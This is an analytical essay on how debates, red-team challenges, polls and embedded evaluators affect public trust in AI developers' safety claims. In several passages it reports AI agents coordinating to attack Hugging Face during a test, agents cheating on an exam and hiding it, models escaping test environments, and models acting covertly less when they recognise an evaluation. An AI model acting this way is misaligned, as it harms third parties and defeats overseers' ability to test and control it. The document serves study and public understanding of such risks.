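Much of the remaining disagreement was about the more distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe effects included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also points out that some people who call themselves sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe and expect it to take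 much longer.

The two groups also started from different assumptions about who has to prove what. The sceptics thought that predictions of human extinction need strong evidence because the outcome would be extraordinary, and that the world usually changes more slowly than enthusiasts or pessimists predict. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people is so unusual that past experience is a poor guide. Debaters can state both assumptions clearly without giving anyone a reason to change their own.

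*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI on a popular podcast, supports this account. It finds that the two sides disagree mainly about causes, predictions, and the nature of intelligence and control, and less about morals. That is mildly encouraging for debate organisers, because evidence can in principle settle a disagreement about causes. Rosenberg (2025) presents the collaboration in a scientific journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, as an exploration of the method's limits.

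The Harvard newcomers moved 12 points in an hour, while neither group of forecasters moved more than 5 points in several weeks. The forecasters may have moved less because they already knew the main arguments, or because they faced opponents who could answer back, while the Harvard audience heard mostly one side.

### Three open challenges

Open challenges seem better than debates for testing an AI developer, because the loser can't easily explain away the result. Three of the best-known challenges differed in who set the rules and what the sponsors wanted.

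| Challenge | Who set the rules | Participants | Headline outcome | What the sponsors said about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Nonprofit organisers, with models supplied by the developers | About 2,200 | Participants got models to break their rules in a minority of some 17,000 conversations | It would inform the public and help companies fix flaws |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | 339 | One participant found a method that worked on every forbidden question | The filter may not stop every attack, but makes success much harder |
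| AI agents, 2025 | The security company Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute and others | Nearly 2,000 | Every agent failed, and about 3% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded | Today's agents have serious and persistent weaknesses |

Each sponsor drew a conclusion that suited its interests. The White House supported the event at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and had promised that it would be useful to everyone. Anthropic wanted to show that its filter worked and stressed how much effort it took to beat. Gray Swan sells protection for AI systems, so a contest that exposed many failures helped its business. These interests don't make the claims false, and Anthropic and Gray Swan both published results that let outsiders check them.

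The 2023 event could hardly have changed anyone's trust in a particular company, because the organisers gave the eight models code names and participants didn't know whose model they were attacking. This probably helped persuade the companies to take part, but it also meant that no developer was publicly faulted for a weak model or credited for a strong one.

The organisers of all three challenges counted successful attacks. To measure the challenges' effect on issue credibility, they would have had to ask spectators, before and after the result, how much they trusted a named developer to keep its models safe. Participants would be a poor substitute for spectators, since people who have just spent a week breaking into a system will naturally see it as vulnerable.

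### The breach of July 2026

The most widely discussed test of an AI developer in 2026 was a July cybersecurity test that nobody had meant the public to see. During the test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents secretly co-ordinated, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own.

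This had some advantages over a staged public demonstration. OpenAI hadn't chosen the conditions with spectators in mind, and the victim was a real company. OpenAI also admitted that the containment had failed, so people didn't have to rely on a commentator to tell them.

Two months later, on 17 September, the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* released a debate of more than two hours about whether AI could drive humanity extinct. Infobae's *Uno cree que la IA nos va a extinguir* (2026) reports that it had 1.6 million views on YouTube in less than a day. The host asked four guests to write down their probability of extinction. Soares wrote that his was much higher than 10%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called extinction guaranteed if anyone builds a machine better than people at every mental task. Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, said zero, and Andrew McAfee, a researcher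 at MIT, said roughly zero.

All four accepted the facts of the breach. Soares described agents that had cheated in an exam and then tried to hide it. Zitron didn't dispute this, but he blamed the companies rather than the technology. He said he disagreed with much of what the alarmed guests believed, but that they all agreed the companies were behaving recklessly. By the end, he had raised his estimate from zero to 1%. He was thinking of human error with chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure, not of machines with a will of their own.

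McAfee conceded that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents and that he had underestimated AI's progress, but he didn't change his estimate of the risk of extinction. He also argued that slowing AI down would cost lives, since self-driving cars could prevent most of the 40,000 deaths a year on American roads. Before calling for regulation, he would want to see something like an AI seizing San Francisco's driverless taxis and running people over for a week while no one could stop it.

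A sceptic can accept that a developer failed badly, and think it less competent, without changing his view of the risk of extinction. Zitron and McAfee are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and Zitron had a low opinion of AI companies long before July. But their answers show why a poll about the dangers of AI is a poor measure of trust in OpenAI.

### Polls before and after

To measure the net change in trust in OpenAI, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about OpenAI and another developer, such as Google, shortly before 16 July and again soon afterwards. Google would be an imperfect control, because the breach may have reduced trust in it too.

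The repeated poll question closest in time is about AI in general. Since March 2026, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked Americans whether AI is having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% said it was in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest share so far.

Both polls were taken after the breach. The September poll questioned 1,277 people, and if the August poll was about the same size, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The difference would need to be nearly four points to be significant by the usual test. If the rise was real, it had several possible causes. The three reports on the breach came out in late August. In September, a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and leading AI companies called for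 a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed in the news.

In the same September poll, 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. This question comes much closer to measuring the industry's credibility on safety, but without earlier results for the same question, it shows only that credibility was low in September.

Trust had probably been falling for some time. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' views of AI were getting worse even as they used it more. Gallup (2026) also reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened this year after improving for two years, and that the change was largest among young adults. A lower reading in August than in May would therefore be likely even without a breach, just as the control group's reading fell in the Belgian experiment.

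Polls about particular developers usually have no comparable poll from the other side of July, whether before or after. In August, CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry figures to handle AI responsibly. unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reports that about 70% distrusted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and about 75% distrusted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least, at 65%.

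More people distrusted Amodei than Altman a month after Altman's company had let its agents attack another firm. This doesn't show that the breach had no effect, because distrust of Altman might have been 50% in June and risen since, while distrust of Amodei might have been 75% all along. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) made Amodei's result its headline, which a reader could easily take for a verdict on something Anthropic had done.

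Much of this distrust can't have come from public contests or exposed failures. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of American adults had heard of OpenAI's ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. Among people under 30, 59% had heard of Claude. If the two surveys reached similar people, at least 16 in every 100 young Americans distrusted the head of Anthropic without having heard of its main product. Their answers presumably reflected their opinion of technology executives in general.

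Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei called the public mood "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades and covers governments and companies in general. He didn't think a publicity campaign could repair it, and suggested that curing cancer might. He has an interest in an explanation that doesn't single out his own company. Still, the CNBC results support his explanation, because respondents gave nine quite different people similar marks.

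General distrust of this kind would limit how much any one event can change people's trust. Someone who already distrusts every AI company can't lose much more trust in OpenAI, and may see a passed test as more publicity.

TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 50% for big technology companies and 52% for arms manufacturers. The figure for AI companies was 76% among people who never use AI and 34% among daily users. Using AI every day may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products. Either way, opinion seems to be linked to how often people use AI, which a news story about a breach is unlikely to change much. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) adds that people trust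 the makers of AI even less than they trust AI, which is another reason not to treat trust in one as a measure of trust in the other.

Some polls track named companies over time. The yearly Axios Harris poll scores the reputations of 100 highly visible companies, and Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic ranked 15th. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the 75% who distrusted its chief executive in August. The breach probably doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic's agents didn't carry it out. The two polls had different questions and respondents, and a company's reputation covers much more than whether its chief executive will act responsibly.

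The Axios figures also show that Americans' views of OpenAI increasingly differ by party. In 2024, its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026, the gap was 12 points. The Belgian results on party supporters would suggest that Democrats may have seen the breach as confirming what they already thought, while Republicans gave it little weight. In that case, the average might barely move while the gap grew.

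Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) describes the most suitable data, which come from a daily survey in more than 40 countries. The survey asks people whether they trust particular AI brands to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". A researcher could use the daily answers to compare trust in OpenAI with trust in other developers in the weeks around 16 July and 26 August, much as Le Pennec and Pons compared voters in the days around a debate. The report's general findings come from a survey on 6 May, so they provide a baseline but don't measure what happened in July.

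The same daily figures could help measure the effects of hearings. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists testimony about AI agent incidents that Chris Painter of METR gave to the US Senate on 30 September, and OpenAI testified in Sydney in October. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll came before both, so it can't show whether either had any effect. If answers to the same question changed later, the change would still be hard to attribute to a hearing, because few people watch a whole hearing and many other things happen in the same month.

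### A successful demonstration and a label

In experiments, researchers decide what people see, so they can separate its effect from that of other events. *Announcing ‘The 2026 AI Sentiment Report’* (2026) describes a survey by Intercom, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. Halfway through the survey, Intercom showed each respondent a short video of an agent solving a real customer's problem, then asked the same questions again. The share with positive feelings about such agents rose from 49% to 74%.

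That is a far larger change than any of the debates produced, but there are good reasons to doubt it would last. Respondents answered again within minutes and could easily guess what the company hoped to hear. Intercom had no comparison group that watched a different video or no video. Most importantly, it had picked a case in which the agent succeeded. This was a display in Collins's sense, because nobody was trying to make the agent fail. A fairer test would show some people a random sample of real conversations, including those that ended with an angry customer. Intercom itself cautions that feeling positive about the technology isn't the same as trusting it.

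Outside audits are a more promising way to earn trust because someone other than the company does the checking. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) studied certification labels, which tell users that an auditor has examined an AI system and found it trustworthy. In a survey of 302 people, a label increased both trust in the system and willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. The survey covered AI systems in imagined situations rather than developers such as OpenAI, and reading a label is very different from watching an opponent attack a claim.

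A certification label also conveys only positive results. To learn whether audits help people trust the right developers, researchers would have to show some respondents a failed audit. Jaffe and colleagues' respondents gave more weight to an election audit's procedure than to its findings. If people treat audits of AI developers the same way, a company could gain trust by hiring a respected auditor even when the auditor's report is bad.

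## What is different when the safety claim comes from an AI developer?

Most of the evidence so far concerns politicians, vaccine advocates and a nuclear electricity board. An AI developer defending a safety claim differs from them in at least six ways. Each difference suggests a prediction about how much trust will change, or whether the change will reflect the truth of the claim. The evidence for these predictions is mostly indirect, because it comes from studies of other kinds of organisation, or from tests of AI models rather than of audiences.

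### Does any developer own AI safety?

If AI safety is an unowned issue, a developer that performs well in a debate should gain more trust, and keep it longer, than one that has to displace an established leader. In the Belgian experiment, only the gain on the unowned issue was still visible after two months.

The polls suggest that no developer has a secure lead in public opinion on safety. About half of American adults hadn't heard of Anthropic's Claude in June 2026, and in August young Americans gave nine industry figures similarly poor ratings. Anthropic's 15th place in the Axios Harris ranking is evidence for a lead, but that ranking covers a company's whole reputation. Anthropic talks about safety a great deal, so people may think of it first when they think of safety, but that wouldn't show that they consider it the most competent. To find out which developer they do consider most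 competent, a pollster would have to name the developers and ask which would do the best job of preventing harm from its models.

Even if nobody owns AI safety, the Belgian result may not carry over, because it concerned defence, which got very little attention at the time. AI safety gets much more. In a September poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. An issue can be unowned because people have never thought about it, or because they have thought about it and distrust everyone. A good performance should help more in the first case, and judging by the August poll, AI safety looks more like the second.

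Party loyalty could also limit how much a debate persuades people. By May, OpenAI's reputation score differed by 12 points between Republicans and Democrats. If that gap extends to safety, a good debate might mainly please people who already liked the company. But partisans in Ghana came to view the other side's candidate more favorably after hearing him at length, so a party gap doesn't rule out persuasion. A little-known developer seems fairly likely to gain more from a good debate than a famous developer would, but whether it would keep that gain is much less certain.

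### The developer controls the test

Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, just as a fire investigator can test batteries bought in a shop, but they usually can't test models the company hasn't released. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A public test of Claude that autumn could have gone perfectly without showing whether any of those three was safe. Test results for a released model also go out of date within months, when the company replaces it.

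The developer often also has a say in what testers can publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Reuters has seen a contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. When developers publish their own results, outsiders may not be able to interpret them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic marking, were the only tests of bioweapon risk with clearly interpretable results. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's bioweapon risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

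A careful observer should therefore give a developer's pass less weight than a pass on a test the developer couldn't influence, and should discount it further whenever the model changes. Ordinary viewers' reactions are harder to predict. They may never ask who chose the test, but they might well react if told that the company did, since the respondents who judged election audits cared a lot about who carried them out.

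Developers' control hasn't prevented all criticism. In May, before either company had promised evaluators more access, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR is a nonprofit that depends on developers for access to their models, yet it judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions. But the public can't know how many critical findings went unpublished, so one published criticism doesn't show that evaluators are generally free to publish.

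### Putting evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These evaluators could follow a model through training, test it before release and ask staff what went wrong. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One obvious flaw is that banks don't choose their examiners.

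The hardest part of the negotiations was deciding what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

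Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's agreement with METR. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) covers OpenAI's programme. The blogger thezvi quotes the detailed conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

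| | Anthropic, announced 15 October | OpenAI, announced 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to Slack, the internal messaging system; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
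| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can object publicly | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

METR's position at Anthropic comes fairly close to what Amodei promised. Other evaluators there have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

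OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The blogger thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

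Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired accuse the company of abandoning the promise. They are hardly neutral, but the published terms support their accusation. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

A METR report of 5 November is the clearest example of what inside access can achieve, although it came from a separate project that began before the September promises. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration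 that was occurring."

No test of a released model could have shown that. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. An embedded evaluator can therefore correct a developer's claims, but the audience still can't examine the evidence. For most people, whether to trust Anthropic then depends partly on whether they trust METR. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

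### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a battery, an AI model may pick up on signs that it is being tested and respond differently. Researchers call recognizing the test "evaluation awareness". In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the test lasted. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but an AI model may behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it.

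In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI gave OpenAI's reasoning models artificial tasks in which they could act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. These models write out their thinking before they act, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers added or removed such remarks and found that the models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the task as a test. A model could therefore do well partly because it appears to be in a test. The tasks were simulations designed to elicit covert actions, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would act covertly in ordinary use.

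Newer work confirms that models can often tell tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the detector picked out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers agree less about whether this recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the recent findings. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention being in a test. But when Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in models that anyone can download, the models' answers changed very little. Their study used different models and examined answers rather than covert actions, so it doesn't overturn the 2025 finding. Editing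 the written reasoning may also miss part of the effect. Deckenbach and colleagues suggest that what models learn about evaluations during training may make them behave more safely even when their reasoning never mentions a test.

A careful observer should give a pass less weight the more easily the model could recognise the test. Suppose the strong test from earlier catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it and 20% of those that do. If half of dangerous models recognise it, the test catches 55% of them overall. A pass then lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 31%, rather than to the 9% it would be if none recognised the test. A failure is still strong evidence of a flaw, since a model that misbehaves even when it appears to recognise a test is unlikely to behave better in ordinary use.

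This is a particular problem for public demonstrations, because a challenge in front of an audience, with a dramatic temptation and a clear right answer, probably resembles a test more than ordinary work does. That resemblance may also make it more convincing to viewers.

One remedy is to intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Testers need access to the model's internals to do this, which is a strong argument for embedding them. Evaluators can also withhold a verdict. The same paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was honest,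 but it would not have told an audience whether the model had passed or failed.

### Claims about rare future harms

Developers also make claims about accidents that have never happened and about models that don't exist yet. If a company says its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, no single debate or test can prove it right. This suggests that debates and tests should mostly affect people's trust in narrow claims, such as a company's claim that it can contain its agents, and have little effect on their beliefs about catastrophe.

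The sceptics in the September podcast debate fit this prediction, since they hardly changed their estimates of extinction risk after the Hugging Face breach. The Harvard audience doesn't fit it, because its average estimate of the risk of catastrophe rose even though nobody had tested anything. An event can evidently change opinions on a question it can't settle, and in such cases a change in trust doesn't show that trust is better justified.

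Better evidence still leaves a lot of uncertainty. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR thought the company could be improving anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. These figures describe something that was already happening, and a forecast of how likely a future model is to escape control will be much less certain.

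A developer can make its claim easier to check by dividing it into statements about the present. In its work at OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider could find evidence against any of these within months.

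METR's publications include a similar exercise from October, in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. An audience could learn something definite from a result like that. But even if all four of Apollo's claims survived, the audience would still need an argument connecting them to the next ten years, and critics could reasonably reject that argument.

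### When a company calls its own product dangerous

The heads of AI developers say publicly that their technology could end in disaster, whereas battery makers don't announce that their batteries could burn down a city. Some listeners may find the AI warnings candid, since a company would normally prefer to hide a danger. Others may hear them as advertising, since a product that could threaten civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful. Still others may wonder why the company is still building the technology.

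A warning probably makes an audience think the company is more honest and its product more powerful, but less confident that the company can keep the product safe. A poll question about "trust" alone would not separate these judgments. The August poll offers little evidence that candour builds trust, because about 75% of young Americans distrusted Amodei after years of public warnings. But they might have distrusted him even more without the warnings.

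METR's November report shows how hard it can be to tell candour from advertising. It came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever. The news that the company was improving its models twice as fast would alarm people worried about losing control of AI, but it would also attract investors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, but readers can't tell how much each reason counted.

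The reasoning about costly signals suggests that a developer's warning is weak evidence of honesty if it makes the company look impressive, because issuing it does the company little harm. An admission that gives customers a reason to leave or regulators a reason to act is better evidence.

One company's failure may also lower trust in all AI developers, especially among people who know little about the individual companies. A rival could instead gain by looking careful in comparison. Either reaction could be mistaken, but lower trust in every developer can be fair. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, which gave some support to anyone who had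 trusted Anthropic less after OpenAI's failure.

### AI that argues the company's case

Unlike a battery maker, an AI developer can use its product to help defend the company. The AI can prepare the speaker, answer viewers' questions and talk to thousands of people at once. A developer that uses it this way might therefore win more trust than an equally safe company that relies on people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive such systems are. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something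 neutral. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the proposal again.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
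| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them then returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, a difference that chance could easily explain.

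In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

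That suggests AI would have a much smaller advantage in a public debate, where both sides get the same time and nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. A debate also has an opponent who can answer each claim. In the experiment, the only person who could object was the one being persuaded, who usually knew less about the subject. In a private conversation, an AI can respond to one person's doubts, while a speaker on stage has to address everyone at once. Viewers of a debate also hear the audience's reactions and the commentary. The experiments measured opinions about policy, and people may be more suspicious of a chatbot that defends the company that made it.

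AI could still matter before and after the event, although the coaching result suggests that a speaker may gain little from practising with it. Afterwards, a viewer might ask a chatbot, possibly the company's own product, whether the company's engineer was right. AI did best in this kind of private conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could bias such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

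Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. The researchers didn't vary accuracy, so these are only correlations. Still, they give no reason to expect that trust won in private conversations would be better placed, whereas in a debate a good critic can at least point out a false claim.

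When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. However, a developer's chatbot could repeat its case every week, and the experiments did not test how much repetition would add.

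### A study that could test the predictions

Researchers could begin with an invented developer that claims its AI assistant will never reveal one customer's password to another. They would build one version of the assistant that keeps passwords secret, which makes the claim true, and another with a planted flaw that makes the claim false.

Participants would read a short description of the company and rate its competence and trustworthiness on safety from 0 to 10. The researchers would then randomly assign them to watch one of three videos of equal length:

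- a debate in which a competent critic questions the company's engineer and attacks the assistant
- a statement by the engineer with nobody to challenge it
- a film about something unrelated

Everyone would rate the company again immediately afterwards and two months later. Comparing the debate with the unrelated film would show how much the debate changed trust, and comparing it with the statement would show what effect the critic had.

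Half of the debate group would see the critic attack the sound assistant, and the other half would see the critic attack the flawed one. If trust follows accuracy, those who saw the sound assistant should trust the company more. The unopposed statement would use the same wording whether the claim was true or false.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

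people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (effect)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. Assuming a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.3 needs about 700 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 needs about 1,570. These effect sizes are realistic because the Belgian clips raised scores by about 0.3 at first, and the one lasting gain was 0.2.

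The study needs far fewer participants if the analysis adjusts for the earlier ratings. If these correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, the adjustment multiplies the required sample sizes by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, which gives about 360 and 800 per group. Subtracting each person's first score from the second instead gives about 420 and 940.

The researchers would have to start with more people than this, because some won't return. In the first three of the persuasion experiments, about 69% of participants answered the later survey. At that rate, the researchers would need to start with about 1,170 people to get 800 answers at the end.

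Using an invented company also makes it easier to measure lasting effects. Unlike Davis and colleagues, the researchers could wait until the final survey to explain the deception, because a false belief about a company that doesn't exist is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the basic study could not show how party loyalty or an existing reputation affects the result. Further versions could test this and the other predictions.

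| Difference | What to change | Result that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | Compare an unknown developer with one that has a strong reputation for safety | The established developer gains as much and keeps it as long |
| Control of the test | Tell half the viewers that the company chose the test | They trust the company as much as the others do |
| Recognising the test | Tell half the viewers that the assistant probably recognised the test | A pass raises their trust just as much |
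| Rare future harms | Ask separately about leaked passwords and about catastrophe | Both answers change equally |
| Admitting danger | Add a warning to half of the statements, and ask separately about honesty and competence | Honesty and competence rise or fall together |
| One firm's failure | Ask about a rival before and after the flawed assistant fails | The rival's score stays the same |
| AI as advocate | Let some people question the company's chatbot instead of watching its engineer | The chatbot wins no more trust than the engineer |

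Some of these versions need many more people. To find out whether the debate has a different effect when viewers learn that the company chose the test, the researchers would need four groups. Each group would watch either the debate or the unrelated film, with or without that information. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points between the two effects takes about 1,400 people in each group, or about 710 if the researchers adjust for earlier ratings.
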